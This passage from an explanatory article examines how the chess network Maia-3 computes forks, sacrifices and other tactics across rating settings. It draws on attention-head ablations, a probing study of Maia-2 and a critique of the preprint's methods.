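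| Forking piece | Fork, 700 to 2500 | Fork, 700 to 1100 only | Best alternative, 700 to 2500 | Blunder, 700 to 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | +0.52 | +0.36 | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| Bishop | +0.55 | +0.26 | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Knight | +0.88 | +0.50 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| Rook | +0.52 | +0.29 | +0.26 | +0.22 |

The centre moved deeper at all 18 steps for all four pieces. When Litman shuffled the ratings within each position 1,000 times, shifts this large were very rare (p < 0.001). For knight forks, more than half of the shift happened below 1100, so the centre moved more between beginner and moderate players than between moderate players and experts.

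Quiet moves also shift deeper, so part of the effect is unrelated to tactics. The network's growing confidence in good moves does not fully explain the shift either, because moves that become less likely as the rating rises also shift deeper. These include the blunders and the best alternative, whose probability falls from 13 to 15 percent to 6 to 9 percent. The blunders may shift deeper because deeper heads suppress them more strongly at high ratings, which the measure would record as a deeper centre.

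At higher ratings, a fork's logit also passes 75 percent of its final value at a deeper layer. This check involves no ablation, but it is not fully independent. If late heads add more to the fork's logit at high ratings, they raise its final value and therefore the 75 percent threshold. The logit will then tend to pass the threshold later, even if the early layers work exactly as before.

Litman reports a suggestion by the psychologist Tom Griffiths that a more skilled network should compute features such as forks earlier, leaving more layers to use them. The observed shift is in the opposite direction, and the preprint compares it with evidence that human experts plan further ahead. But computing a feature in a later layer is not the same as planning more moves ahead, and the lengths of the puzzles don't support the comparison. Mates in one, two and three moves show similar shifts, with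 overlapping margins of error.

### Three heads behind the knight result

Head 8 in layer 2 (L2H8) supports forks by all four pieces, and ablating it lowers a fork's logit by 0.5 to 0.75 at every rating. It seems to attend to valuable pieces that stand close together on a diagonal. It provides a large share of the total effect at low ratings, but this share falls as the rating rises because other heads contribute more, as with the layer 2 head in the invented example.

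L5H2 and L7H12 are the heads whose effects on knight forks grow, by a factor of four to eight between skill settings 700 and 2500. At 2500, they together make up about 30 percent of the total effect. L5H2 attends in the pattern of a knight's move, mostly from a valuable piece's square to a square where a knight would attack both that piece and another. L7H12 follows a similar but less precise pattern. Litman suggests that the early head finds pieces worth attacking and that the later heads add more specialised geometry.

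These descriptions come from attention maps of one randomly generated position, and the "knight auditor" shows that a knight-shaped pattern can be misleading. L5H2 might support useful knight moves of all kinds rather than forks specifically. Ablating it on pawn forks and ordinary knight moves, as Litman did with the smaller network, would show which is right. L5H2 belongs to a different network from head 5 in the posts, so the shared layer number means little.

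The edited boards suggest that the knight's larger shift involves more than how the knight moves. In these positions, the fork shifts by 0.86 layers, a knight move that only gives check by 0.40, and one that only attacks the queen by 0.34. Litman notes that the fork's shift exceeds the sum of the other two, but their average is a better comparison. If the fork's computation were just the other two combined, its centre of mass at each rating would lie between theirs, and its shift would be about 0.4 unless the balance between them changed a lot with the rating. The shift Litman found is more than twice that, which points to something specific to forks. In the smaller network, by contrast, the logits were close to additive.

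### Whether a low rating removes the information

If deeper heads do less at a low rating, the network may no longer represent the tactic, or it may represent it but not act on it. *Playing Dumb* tested this on Maia-2, which also takes ratings as input, by training probes for 172 facts about the board, including which pieces are under threat and whether a piece is forking others. Average accuracy was about 96 percent, and for a typical fact it varied by only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93 percent accurate at the lowest.

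The study then examined positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest skill setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Set to a rating below 1200, the network chose the best move in 14.4 percent of these positions. Retraining only the output layer, separately for each of 71 facts, raised this to 82.8 percent. The figure was still 80.0 percent when the new layers were trained only on activations from the highest setting, so the activations at low settings must already contain much of the information needed for the better moves.

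The retraining also biased the output layers towards one kind of response. For each fact, the training positions were only those where the best move dealt with it, for example by moving or defending a threatened piece. On positions selected for other facts, the new layers did worse than the original ones at all but the lowest settings. The gain may therefore come partly from this bias, much as steering Leela towards aggression could help on puzzles without improving its judgement. The 172 facts also describe only the current board, so the study can't show whether a low rating removes information about the later moves that justify a sacrifice.

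### Sacrifices and other tactics

For tactics other than his own forks, Litman used 350 Lichess-tagged puzzles for each theme. In each position, he compared the shift of the solution's move with that of the network's best other move. For royal knight forks, which attack the king and queen, the solution shifted by 0.850 layers and the best other move by 0.337, a difference of 0.513.

| Theme | Excess shift, 700 to 2500 | 95% interval |
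|---|---|---|
| Royal knight fork (Litman's own 500 positions) | +0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |
| Smothered mate (given by a knight) | +0.300 | 0.258 to 0.344 |
| Discovered attack | +0.279 | 0.220 to 0.344 |
| Fork, any piece and targets | +0.202 | 0.156 to 0.249 |
| Mate in one | +0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Mate in three | +0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Pin | +0.084 | 0.039 to 0.131 |
| Sacrifice | +0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |

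Of the 13 puzzle themes Litman tested, sacrifice is the only one whose interval includes zero. This means that as the rating rises, the centre of mass for the solution moves about as far as it does for the best other move. If both shifted by 0.35 layers, for example, the excess would be zero. Maia-3 may still detect sacrifices, and its attention heads may still contribute. The heads that support a sacrifice could all become several times more influential at high ratings without moving the centre, as long as their influence grew in proportion.

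The sacrifice tag also combines very different moves. It includes queen sacrifices that force mate, a rook given up for a bishop, and a knight offered on g6, and in some puzzles the sacrifice comes only after the first move. Combining different moves can hide large differences between them. For forks, the excess is 0.513 when a knight forks king and queen but only 0.202 for the general fork tag. If knight sacrifices shifted deeper and rook sacrifices did not, the average could still be close to zero. The themes may therefore differ partly because they contain different proportions of knight moves. Comparing knight sacrifices with other knight moves in similar positions would remove this problem.

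The gap between sacrifices and other themes is also less certain than the table may suggest, because the intervals for sacrifices and pins overlap slightly. All these results come from one of Maia-3's three sizes, although Litman says early results from the other two agree. The preprint's only author also wrote the software and the rules that select the forks, so an error in either could affect many of the results. The method ablates only attention heads, one at a time, so it misses feed-forward steps and can underestimate the importance of heads that do the same job.

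The more direct experiment would be to ablate heads on individual sacrifices and see which heads the move depends on. Litman's *One attention head carries knight forks* (2026), a post introducing the software, sets this as an exercise without giving the answer, using a position from Paul Morphy's "Opera Game" of 1858. White gives up the queen with check on b8, a knight captures it, and a rook mates on d8. This line has the same structure as the knight sacrifice on g6, so it would also be a natural place to look in Maia-3 for a head like Leela's L12H12, which links the later move back to the sacrifice.
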